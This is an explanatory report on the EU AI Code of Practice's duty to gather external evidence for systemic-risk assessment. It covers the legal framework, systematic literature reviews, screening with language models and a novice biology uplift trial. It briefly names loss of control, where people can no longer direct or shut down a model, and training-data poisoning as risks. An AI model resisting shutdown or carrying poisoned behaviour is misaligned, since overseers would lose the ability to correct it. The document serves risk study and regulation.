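# Model-independent evidence in systemic risk analysis under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

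## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the steps of a systemic risk assessment

Model-independent information is evidence about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that does not come from testing a particular model. It includes scientific literature, incident records, market analyses, forecasts and the views of experts or affected people. The term comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Companies that have signed the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, called Signatories, must gather this information when they analyse systemic risks, the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

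### The models and the duties of their providers

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a tool for screening job applicants, and for the general-purpose AI models that many systems run on. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build them into many products. Article 53 requires providers of these models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55.

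Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because applying this definition to each new model would be slow, the Act also presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. A chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost 800 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would need about a month. A provider may contest the presumption.

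The number of companies this covers is disputed. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. Their statement opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. In it, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and they asked the European Commission to update the threshold or explore criteria based on capabilities.

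Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses and routes to misuse); assess and mitigate systemic risks; track serious incidents and report them to the authorities; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence, as Arab48 noted in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Article 2, in the consolidated text of the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is based.

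The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq reported in *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

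### What signing the Code achieves

The Code sets out how a provider should assess a systemic risk, which Article 55 leaves open. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

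An "adequate" code of practice carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Under EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat its product as compliant until they can show otherwise. The Code confers no such presumption. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms this, stating that codes of practice "have limited legal effect". A Signatory that carries out every measure therefore has a strong argument that it complies with Article 55, but the AI Office may still find a breach.

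The Commission promises that Signatories will have a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that Signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union. Article 56(6) had originally granted that power (European Union, 2024). The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. An implementing act might have given the Code a firmer legal footing, although the Commission endorsed the Code in 2025 without one.

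The other provisions relevant here are unchanged. The amendments do not touch Articles 51 to 55, so the compute threshold and the duties in Article 55 remain the same. The definition of systemic risk has not changed either. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, likewise found no suspension or deferral of the obligations on general-purpose models. The well-known postponements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring.

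The Code itself does not appear to have changed either. In September 2026 the Commission's page still listed the chapters of 10 July 2025. The drafting chairs had suggested a review about every two years. The Commission has also published guidance on how to read individual parts of the Code, such as *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of who inside a company should answer for systemic risk.

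### Signatories and non-signatories

The Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 Signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. TechInformed reported that Meta had called the Code too restrictive and refused to sign any of it. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

The number of Signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach. An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 names, and the eight no longer on it, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are not developers of frontier models. Many of the remaining Signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter has little practical effect on them. The chapter's reach depends mostly on the large American developers, and all of them except Meta have accepted it.

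Companies may sign the Code at any time. Those that don't must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, but for systemic risk it has the same commitments as OpenAI or Google. Meta has not committed to the Code's method of assessing systemic risk, which includes gathering external evidence. Article 55 still obliges it to assess the systemic risks of any model that falls under the Act's definition, and it would have to explain to the AI Office why its own method is good enough.

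### From identifying a risk to reporting it

A Signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), which describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. Throughout a model's life, the Signatory then runs lighter tests at fixed trigger points, for example after a certain amount of training compute. It also monitors the model once it is on the market and takes account of serious incidents. The Signatory must complete a full assessment at least once before the model goes on the market.

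The full assessment begins with identification, which has two parts. The company first compiles a list of risks that its model might pose, using external evidence, what it knows about this model and similar ones, and anything relevant that the AI Office or its scientific panel has communicated. It then examines the nature and sources of those risks and decides which are systemic. Four further risks, the "specified" systemic risks, go into the assessment whatever this search turns up:

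- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it easier to cause an attack or accident with such materials, or makes the result worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

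The company next writes scenarios for each risk, each describing one way the harm could come about. For cyber offence, a criminal group might use the model to find flaws in hospital software and write working attack code, then demand a ransom from several hospitals at once. The Code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so long as both are "appropriate".

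Analysis is the longest step. For each risk it has five elements, which may overlap and which the company may need to repeat:

1. External evidence. Measure 3.1 of the chapter obliges the company to gather model-independent information relevant to the risk. In the hospital scenario this could include records of past ransomware attacks.
2. Model evaluations. The company tests the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (the tools and access it has) and its effects. Benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model, are among the methods. The external evidence must inform the design of these tests.
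3. Risk modelling. The company works through the scenarios with the evidence it has collected, and sets out how a capability could lead to harm.
4. Risk estimation. The company estimates how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a position in a matrix of probability and impact, or a range of percentages and euros.
5. Post-market monitoring. Once the model is in use, the company collects user feedback, watches for patterns of misuse and gives independent evaluators access.

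After the analysis, the company decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, mainly by using systemic risk tiers. These are measurable levels defined by what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but it may use different criteria for any other risk that tiers do not suit. It must also add a safety margin to allow for errors, which can arise when testers fail to bring out everything the model can do (under-elicitation), when the model improves after the assessment, or when users get round its safeguards.

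If a risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and put mitigations in place. These could include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, limiting access to vetted customers, or stronger protection against theft. The company then repeats the assessment, starting with risk identification.

The last step is the Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. The company submits the report by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model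 has not changed.

### Why evaluations alone do not suffice

A company should look beyond its own tests because Article 55 requires it to assess risk, which the AI Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An evaluation measures what a model did in a test setting. Estimating the probability and severity of harm from that result takes information about people and institutions that the test does not contain.

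A simplified calculation for the hospital scenario illustrates the gap. Suppose that N groups attempt such an attack in a year, that each succeeds with probability p₁ if it has the model and p₀ if it does not, and that a successful attack causes damage D. The expected harm that the model adds in a year is then

N × (p₁ − p₀) × D.

A good uplift study can provide some evidence about p₁ − p₀, at least for its participants and tasks. If it finds a difference of 0.02, the model adds one successful attack every five years if ten groups make the attempt each year, and twenty a year if a thousand do. The study doesn't measure N, which has to come from crime statistics, incident records or people who follow such groups. D depends on how well hospitals can keep working without their computers. p₀ rises when another developer releases a comparable model, so the first model then adds less risk than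 before, even though it hasn't changed.

This rough calculation treats attackers as alike and independent of one another, and it fits misuse much better than loss of control, where there may be no attacker to count. But change over time is a problem for loss of control too. Under the chapter's recital on the precautionary principle, companies should extrapolate current adoption rates and research trends when they identify systemic risks, particularly where the science does not yet permit a complete assessment.

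In the autumn of 2026, the Commission also sought information that benchmark scores could not provide. After safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, it asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their risk assessment in response, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

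## What Measure 3.1 requires and where its results are used

Measure 3.1 requires a Signatory to gather model-independent evidence about each systemic risk it has identified, but lets it choose the sources. The official text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), sets out the measure in two sentences and a list of eight methods. How much work the measure requires depends mostly on what "appropriate" means and on the later steps that use the results.

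### The duty and the eight methods

Commitment 3 applies the duty in the first sentence of Measure 3.1 to each identified risk separately, so a company that studied cyber offence thoroughly but gathered nothing about harmful manipulation would not have complied. The second sentence also requires companies to search for the information, with breadth and depth "appropriate for the systemic risk".

The measure then lists eight methods. In the hospital scenario, where criminals use a model to extort several hospitals at once, these methods could yield the following:

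1. Web searches, including open-source intelligence (the systematic collection and analysis of public information): advertisements for AI hacking tools on criminal forums.
2. Literature reviews: research on how long hospitals take to recover from ransomware.
3. Market analyses, for example of what other models can do: evidence that a rival's model already writes working attack code.
4. Reviews of training data, for example for tampering or poisoning (planting data that corrupts a model): malicious code samples in a public dataset.
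5. Historical incident data and incident databases: the number of attacks on hospitals each year.
6. Forecasts of general trends, for example in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data availability and energy use: the year in which a small gang could afford to run a model as capable as today's best.
7. Expert interviews or panels: the views of hospital security staff on which systems would fail first.
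8. Interviews, surveys and consultations with lay people, including vulnerable groups: the experiences of patients whose treatment an attack delayed.

All eight examples are optional. Measure 3.1 introduces them with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so a company may use one, several or something else. Had the drafters written "including", every item would have been compulsory, because the chapter's glossary defines that word as introducing a minimum set. Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring, also lists examples but, unlike Measure 3.1, requires companies to at least take them into account. A company doesn't breach Measure 3.1 merely by skipping forecasts or public consultation, although its search may then be too narrow for a risk on which those sources are very informative.

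### How thorough the search must be

The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Companies can meet this standard through best practices, the state of the art, or innovations that go beyond it. Best practices are the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which lies beyond best practice.

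The definition seems to make best practice the minimum. A practice qualifies only if a handful of companies accept it as the best way of assessing the risk, so the minimum could be low. But if all of them ran only a few web searches, they could not justify this just by pointing to one another, because a practice that is common only because it takes little effort does not qualify.

Measures 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 require "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation, which is a higher standard than Measure 3.1, where the phrase does not appear. The AI Act explains only part of this difference. Article 55(1) mentions the state of the art in point (a), on model evaluation, but not in point (b), on assessing and mitigating systemic risks (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Risk modelling and estimation fall under point (b), as Measure 3.1 does, yet the drafters still required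 the state of the art for them, so its omission from Measure 3.1 looks deliberate.

Recital (a) of the chapter narrows the gap. Signatories recognise there that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Few companies could conclusively rule out the risk of cyber offence from a frontier model with a quick literature search. But "often" leaves room for other exceptions, and recitals in EU law help to interpret duties without creating new ones.

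The European Commission's study of who should answer for systemic risk, which concerns Commitment 8, offers a method for resolving such questions of interpretation. The method is to consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the provision, along with proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. The ordinary meaning of Measure 3.1 favours a company that wants to do less. The surrounding text favours a stricter reading, because a company must use state-of-the-art methods to estimate probability and severity, and even the best method cannot produce a sound estimate for hospital attacks without decent data on attackers and hospitals. The purpose also favours a stricter reading. Under Recital (i), interpretation should focus on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a single web search per risk would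 contribute little to either.

A company's search for evidence therefore probably has to be state of the art for the four specified risks and for any other risk whose estimate depends heavily on external evidence. Best practice may be enough for the remaining risks. Recital (c), on proportionality, supports this division because it ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk.

Proportionality can also help a company choose between sources. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues at the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) applied the principle to model evaluations in a *Science* article, which Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises. They consider an evaluation suitable if it provides enough information about a specific risk, and necessary if no less burdensome evaluation provides comparable information. Finally, they weigh the information against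 the burden. The glossary's definition of "appropriate" includes the first two tests, and recital (c) allows for the third.

They wrote in a personal capacity and only about evaluations, but the scheme also works for external evidence. Suppose a company could read published reports of hospital attacks or interview thirty people who dealt with them. The company can skip the interviews if they would only repeat the reports. But if hospitals keep many attacks quiet, the interviews would provide information that the reports lack, and the company needs another reason to skip them. Cost will rarely be a good reason, because thirty interviews cost little compared with developing a frontier model.

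### Borderline cases

The glossary defines model-independent information as information "not tied to a specific model" that can inform the assessment or mitigation of systemic risk across several models. Two of the eight methods fit this definition poorly. A market analysis of other models' capabilities is about specific models, and a review of training data may concern a dataset that only one model uses.

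For market analyses, "a specific model" is best read as the model under assessment, because otherwise the measure's definition would exclude one of its own examples. This reading creates an overlap with Measure 2.1, which separately requires companies to consider information about similar models when they identify risks. A rival's test results may fall under both measures, but this has few practical consequences because the company must consider the results either way.

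Reviews of training data are harder to classify. They fit the definition when several models share the data, as is common with text from the public web, because a planted document could then affect all of them. But companies normally have to check training data for tampering anyway, to protect against sabotage (Appendix 4.4, reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs). A company could therefore present an existing security check as its external evidence. The check would match an item on the list but would not show how many criminals might misuse the model, so it could hardly be appropriate on its own for a risk such as cyber offence.

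Incident information enters the assessment by two routes. Records of ransomware attacks carried out without AI belong under Measure 3.1. If criminals used the company's own model or a similar one, the incident also falls under Commitment 9, on serious incidents, and then enters risk identification through Measure 2.1. A single database may hold both kinds of record. Reviewing incident databases is optional under Measure 3.1 but close to compulsory under Commitment 9, because Measure 9.1 requires companies to review sources such as police reports, media coverage, research papers and incident databases when they track serious incidents.

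Legal scholars have also treated some post-market monitoring as model-independent information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes model-independent information as including incident reporting and user feedback. The Code, however, lists end-user feedback as a method of post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5, which covers the company's own model from its release until its retirement. A practical way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the information would still be useful if the company abandoned its model and assessed a different one. A survey of how teenagers use chatbots for medical advice would still be useful, but a complaint that the model explained how to disable a hospital's backups would lose most of its value.

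Tests of the model by outsiders are also model evaluations, not external evidence in this sense. Appendix 3.5 generally requires companies to have independent external evaluators test the model, except when the model is "similarly safe" or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.

These evaluators must be "independent external", which the glossary defines as free from the company's control and without financial, operational or management dependence on it. Measure 3.1 does not use that phrase. It refers only to "expert interviews and/or panels", so on a literal reading a panel of the company's own researchers would count. In Recital (e), Signatories recognise the importance of engaging representatives of civil society, academia and other stakeholders. This suggests that the experts should be outsiders, but a recital cannot add a requirement that the Measure omits. The better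 argument against an in-house panel is that it may not make the search broad enough, particularly if its members already designed the evaluations.

### Following one finding through the assessment

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the four specified risks, to evaluate 18 models. They altered the test material while keeping its harmful content, and simulated the contexts in which people might use the models. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they aggregated by worst case than when they took an average. Each score applies to one model, but worst-case scores were lower for all 18, so a company could use this finding as external evidence when assessing another model.

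The company would first consider the finding when it identifies risks under Measure 2.1. The finding does not affect whether cyber offence is included in the assessment, because the specified risks always are. It could matter for other risks, such as radicalising content. If the company was about to drop this risk because an earlier model had a good average score, the finding would give it a reason to reconsider.

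Measure 3.2 requires the finding to inform the company's evaluations, so the company could run each cyber test with many phrasings and report the worst result beside the average.

Measure 3.3 then requires it to take the finding into account in its risk modelling. Criminals don't have to accept the first refusal. If the model helps with a harmful request in a fraction q of phrasings, and the attempts are independent, the probability of getting help at least once in k attempts is

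1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a model refuses 98% of the time (q = 0.02), someone who tries a hundred phrasings has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure may be much lower, because a model that refuses one phrasing is likely to refuse similar ones, and the company may block the account before the hundredth attempt. Still, the average refusal rate is the wrong number to put into the scenario.

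The finding's effect on the estimate required by Measure 3.4 is less obvious. In the earlier formula for expected harm, N × (p₁ − p₀) × D, the finding suggests a higher p₁, the probability that an attack succeeds with the model's help. But rival models have the same weakness, which also raises p₀, the probability of success without this model. If p₁ rises from 0.05 to 0.08 and p₀ from 0.03 to 0.06, the added harm per attack stays the same. The finding provides no information about N, the number of attacks, or D, the damage each one does.

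Finally, Measure 4.1 requires the company to consider the finding when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The finding is most relevant to the safety margin. A company that measured only average performance would need a wider margin than one that also looked for the worst case.

At each of these steps the company must consider the evidence, but it may disagree with it. For instance, if it has good grounds to think that results on public benchmarks are a poor guide to what a determined criminal group would achieve, it can give those results little weight. But it may not leave evidence it has gathered out of its modelling or estimate, because Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require companies to take into account "at least" the information from their own analysis.

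### Gathering evidence before and after identifying a risk

Measure 2.1 requires external evidence for the list of candidate risks, but Measure 3.1 covers evidence relevant to "the systemic risk", which the company has not yet identified when it compiles that list. The company therefore has to search at least twice, first broadly and then with narrower questions. The chapter allows for this repetition.

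Public mental health is one of the examples that companies must draw on when they compile the list. A company that searches broadly might find reports from clinicians about patients who turn to chatbots in a crisis. Once it has decided that the risk is systemic, it would have to find out how many people do this, how old they are and whether they also see a doctor. If it later judges the risk unacceptable and has to start again, under recital (c) it does not have to repeat work that is still valid.

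Mistakes in the broad search are more serious, because the company prepares no scenario, evaluation or estimate for a risk it overlooks, unless that risk is one of the four specified ones. The standard for this search is also the vaguest in the process, because the company can hardly judge whether the breadth of its search is "appropriate for the systemic risk" before it has identified a risk.

The precautionary principle in recital (g) helps to some extent. In EU law generally, this principle lets authorities act against a danger before science has fully established it. The Code's version is narrower, since its only specific instruction is to extrapolate adoption rates and research trends. For example, if the number of people using chatbots during a mental health crisis were doubling every year, a company should consider where that would lead, even if no one had published a clinical study.

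A company therefore cannot conclude that a harm won't occur just because it finds no research on that harm. But the recital does not require the company to treat every imaginable harm as systemic, or to withhold a model whenever data is missing. The recital's specific instruction applies only to risk identification. In the later steps, the safety margin serves a similar purpose.

### Objections to an open list

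Critics have complained, mostly in general terms, that the Code lacks detail. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, found that the final version gives less detail on risk assessment frameworks than earlier drafts and relies more on general principles. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticised the Code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into effective risk management.

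Measure 3.1 is vulnerable to this criticism. A company could run one web search, read two papers, call a sympathetic professor and claim to have used three of the eight methods. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues more fundamentally that the AI Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. If so, it is unclear both what makes a search "appropriate for the systemic risk" and what counts as a systemic risk.

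The usual defence of open lists is that fixed ones go out of date. A list from July 2025 could have named databases that later closed, and would have missed any useful source that appeared afterwards. Fixed lists also encourage companies to write a page under each heading whether or not it is relevant to the risk. For example, a survey of the general public might be essential for assessing harmful manipulation, but would add little to an assessment of how easily specialists could misuse a model to make a nerve agent.

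This defence justifies leaving the methods open, but not leaving companies to guess how much is enough. Official guidance could help with that. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's edition, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the AI Office to provide continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. So far the Commission does not appear to have published a study interpreting Commitments 2 and 3 as it has for Commitment 8. The collection that the Joint Research Centre (2025) released in October covers topics such as high-impact capabilities, the reach of models and safety benchmarks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) comes closest to risk identification, but its advice is about testing models rather than gathering evidence from elsewhere. It recommends combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks and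 saving the most resource-intensive tests for models that pass a threshold or are intended for high-risk uses.

The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office and the companies discuss how to implement individual measures, may provide some answers. Its meeting on 17 July 2026 dealt partly with the Safety and Security Chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The glossary defines best practice by what providers accept, so an understanding reached in the Taskforce could influence what counts as appropriate.

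Token effort would still breach the measure. The company with one web search and two papers has used methods from the list, but its search lacks the breadth and depth that a risk such as cyber offence calls for. This breach would be harder to prove than a skipped compulsory step, which the AI Office could establish quickly. To show that a search was too shallow, the AI Office would have to argue about what a better one would have found, using whatever records the company has kept.

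A small amendment would shift that burden. Measure 3.1 could borrow the wording of Measure 3.5 and require companies to take the eight methods into account. They could still leave out any method that did not suit the risk, but they would have to consider it first and be able to explain why they left it out.

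## Literature reviews, web searches and reviews of training data

For the four specified risks, a company's search for external evidence probably has to be state of the art. In medicine and many other fields, the most rigorous way to search published research is a systematic review. The reviewers write down their question and methods in advance and record their decisions so that others can repeat the work. Measure 3.1 doesn't require this, but the steps of a systematic review show what a quick search leaves out.

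### A systematic review for one risk

Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model could help untrained people do the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Reviewers usually divide such a question into four parts. Here the population could be people with little laboratory experience, the intervention could be access to a large language model, the comparison could be access to the internet alone, and the outcome could be success at laboratory tasks.

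The company then decides where to search. Databases of journal articles such as PubMed and Scopus are a start, but much AI research first appears on preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review. Some of it appears only on the websites of AI companies and government institutes. For the databases, the company combines synonyms for each part of the question into a search string:

`("language model*" OR chatbot* OR "generative AI") AND (novice* OR untrained OR uplift) AND (laborator* OR "wet lab")`

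The asterisk stands for any ending. Each extra synonym brings in more papers, both relevant and irrelevant. As a simple check, the company can see whether the string finds the relevant papers it already knows about.

The company then sets rules for which studies to include. It might accept any controlled comparison since 2023 that measured hands-on work, and exclude studies in which participants only wrote plans. It has to set these rules before it sees the results, or it could tailor them to exclude inconvenient studies.

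Two people then screen the titles and abstracts separately, settle their disagreements and read the remaining papers in full. This is slow. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) cites one review that took 189 days to double-screen 14,923 abstracts, and an estimate that a full review can cost as much as $141,194. A narrow question produces far fewer records, but a company with at least four risks to cover can't take half a year on each before every release. *PARIS* (2026) explains that reviewers can save some time by reading the most promising records first and using a statistical rule to decide when to stop, though they may miss a few papers.

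The company then assesses the quality of the remaining studies. Reviewers of clinical trials check how the researchers assigned participants to groups, whether the assessors knew which group each participant was in, how many participants dropped out and whether the researchers reported every outcome they had planned to measure. For AI studies, the company should also record the exact model version, whether its safeguards were active, how skilled the users were and who funded the work.

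The last step is to synthesize the findings. If several studies measured the same thing, the company can pool their results in a meta-analysis. If there are only a few studies, on different models and tasks, a table and a written explanation of why their results differ will usually represent the evidence more accurately.

The review should also give the date of the last search, which matters more in AI than in most fields. For example, a search on 17 February 2026 would have missed the largest public trial on this question, which is dated the following day. Unlike the EU's rules on monitoring medicines, the Code sets no interval for repeating a search, but a company could repeat it shortly before completing each Model Report.

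### Screening with language models

AI companies could use language models to speed up the screening. In an experiment by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, 18 language models screened papers for three medical reviews and cut one reviewer's workload by 33 to 93%, according to *PARIS*. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) used the same results to count the relevant papers that the models had rejected. In 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review, the model had rejected more than half of the relevant papers.

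Accuracy, the share of papers that a model classifies correctly, hides this problem. In one of the three reviews, only 172 of about 4,500 papers were relevant, so a model that rejected every paper was 96% accurate. Madeyski and colleagues propose counting a missed paper as more costly than a wrongly accepted one:

cost = w × (relevant papers missed) + (irrelevant papers accepted)

With w = 10, the model that rejected everything has a cost of 1,720. Another model, which missed 90 relevant papers and accepted 281 irrelevant ones, was less accurate (92%) but had a lower cost of 1,181. The choice of measure mattered even more in a set of 9,695 software engineering papers, where the most accurate model missed 63% of the relevant papers and the model that ranked first on a cost-weighted measure missed 6%. For a systemic risk, w should probably be well above ten, because a missed trial could distort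 the estimate for a mass-casualty attack, while an irrelevant abstract wastes only a minute.

Many of the models in these tests were small and are now old, so current ones may do much better, but some problems have little to do with a model's size. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) traced disagreements between models and people to ambiguous key terms, too much attention to keywords and wrong guesses about a paper's topic. "Uplift", for instance, is ambiguous because it is also a term in geology and marketing. Abstracts can also be missing, as they were for 13.6% of the papers in the *SESR-Eval* (2025) dataset. Safety reports by AI companies often have no abstract, so a model that screens only titles and abstracts could miss some of the most relevant documents.

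*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, screened papers more carefully. Two models from different developers each assessed every abstract without access to the other's answers, and people checked the doubtful records and those without abstracts. An AI company has a further reason to use another developer's model, because if it used only its own, that model would filter the evidence about its own dangers. The company should also have someone read a random sample of the rejected papers, which is the only direct way to estimate how many relevant ones the screening misses.

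### A randomised trial of novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the trial that a search on 17 February would have missed. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

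For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

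Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With only nine successes, the data fit anything from a large reduction in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

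Other results suggest that the language models helped a little. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

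The formula for expected harm uses the difference p₁ − p₀, but the pooled estimate for the core sequence is a ratio, 1.32. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by this ratio adds about 2 percentage points, and the ends of the ratio's interval give a range from 2 points fewer to 9 points more. These are chances of completing a laboratory exercise with equipment and materials provided. The chance of a successful attack would be lower, because an attacker would also have to obtain the materials and carry out the whole process.

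The internet group may be the most useful part of the trial for a company assessing a stronger model a year later, because its results show what novices can do without AI, which a new model doesn't change. Estimating marginal risk requires a different baseline, though, because by then novices could also use other companies' models.

The trial also gives reason to be cautious about benchmarks. Hong and colleagues had picked these models for their high scores on biology tests, but few novices completed the work with their help. The researchers found a partial explanation in the DNA assembly task, where the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The company can test whether its new model still makes the same mistakes. If it doesn't, the trial is a poor guide to how novices would do on that task with the new model.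 A better model may improve hand skills more slowly, since a better text answer does not teach someone to judge by eye whether cells are healthy.

The trial sets no upper limit for the new model. The interval's upper bound of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models and to beginners with four hours of training in how to use them, 40% of whom never uploaded an image. Trained biologists and organised groups, who might get much more out of a model, did not take part. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", so a company that cited the trial to show that a much stronger model was safe would be ignoring their warning.

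### Problems with the AI literature

Hong and colleagues released their trial as a preprint. A company that excluded preprints to keep its standards high would lose this trial and much of the other recent evidence, but a company that includes them has to do part of the peer reviewers' work itself. Pre-registration makes that work easier. Hong and colleagues publicly recorded their main outcome before the trial began, so a reader can check that they did not choose a more striking one afterwards.

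Studies also go out of date quickly. The last participants finished in August 2025, and the paper, published six months later, already noted newer biology systems that made fewer errors. Because newer models are usually more capable, this affects reassuring findings most. If an older model gave novices substantial help, a stronger one without safeguards probably would too, but a finding that an older model gave them little help may no longer hold.

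Some evidence never becomes public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators sometimes withhold results on biological and chemical risks entirely as too sensitive, and that legal barriers and treaty obligations limit research on toxins designed with AI. A company may therefore have to ask government institutes what they can share.

Studies that find no effect may go unpublished because journals and authors consider them dull, which makes the published average overstate the risk. Companies may also have commercial reasons to withhold alarming results, which biases the average the other way. Statistical checks for such gaps need many studies, and there are only a few on this question. The company doing the review could instead look for registered trials that never reported results and write to the researchers.

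Much of the evidence also comes from the companies under assessment. Bengio and colleagues' graph of model performance on biological and chemical benchmarks, for example, relies on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the Hong trial's two funders was also an industry consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three developers of the tested models. The funders had no authority over the design, but each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. Excluding all such work would leave very little, but a review can record who funded each study and check whether the independent ones reach different conclusions.

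### What the International AI Safety Report can replace

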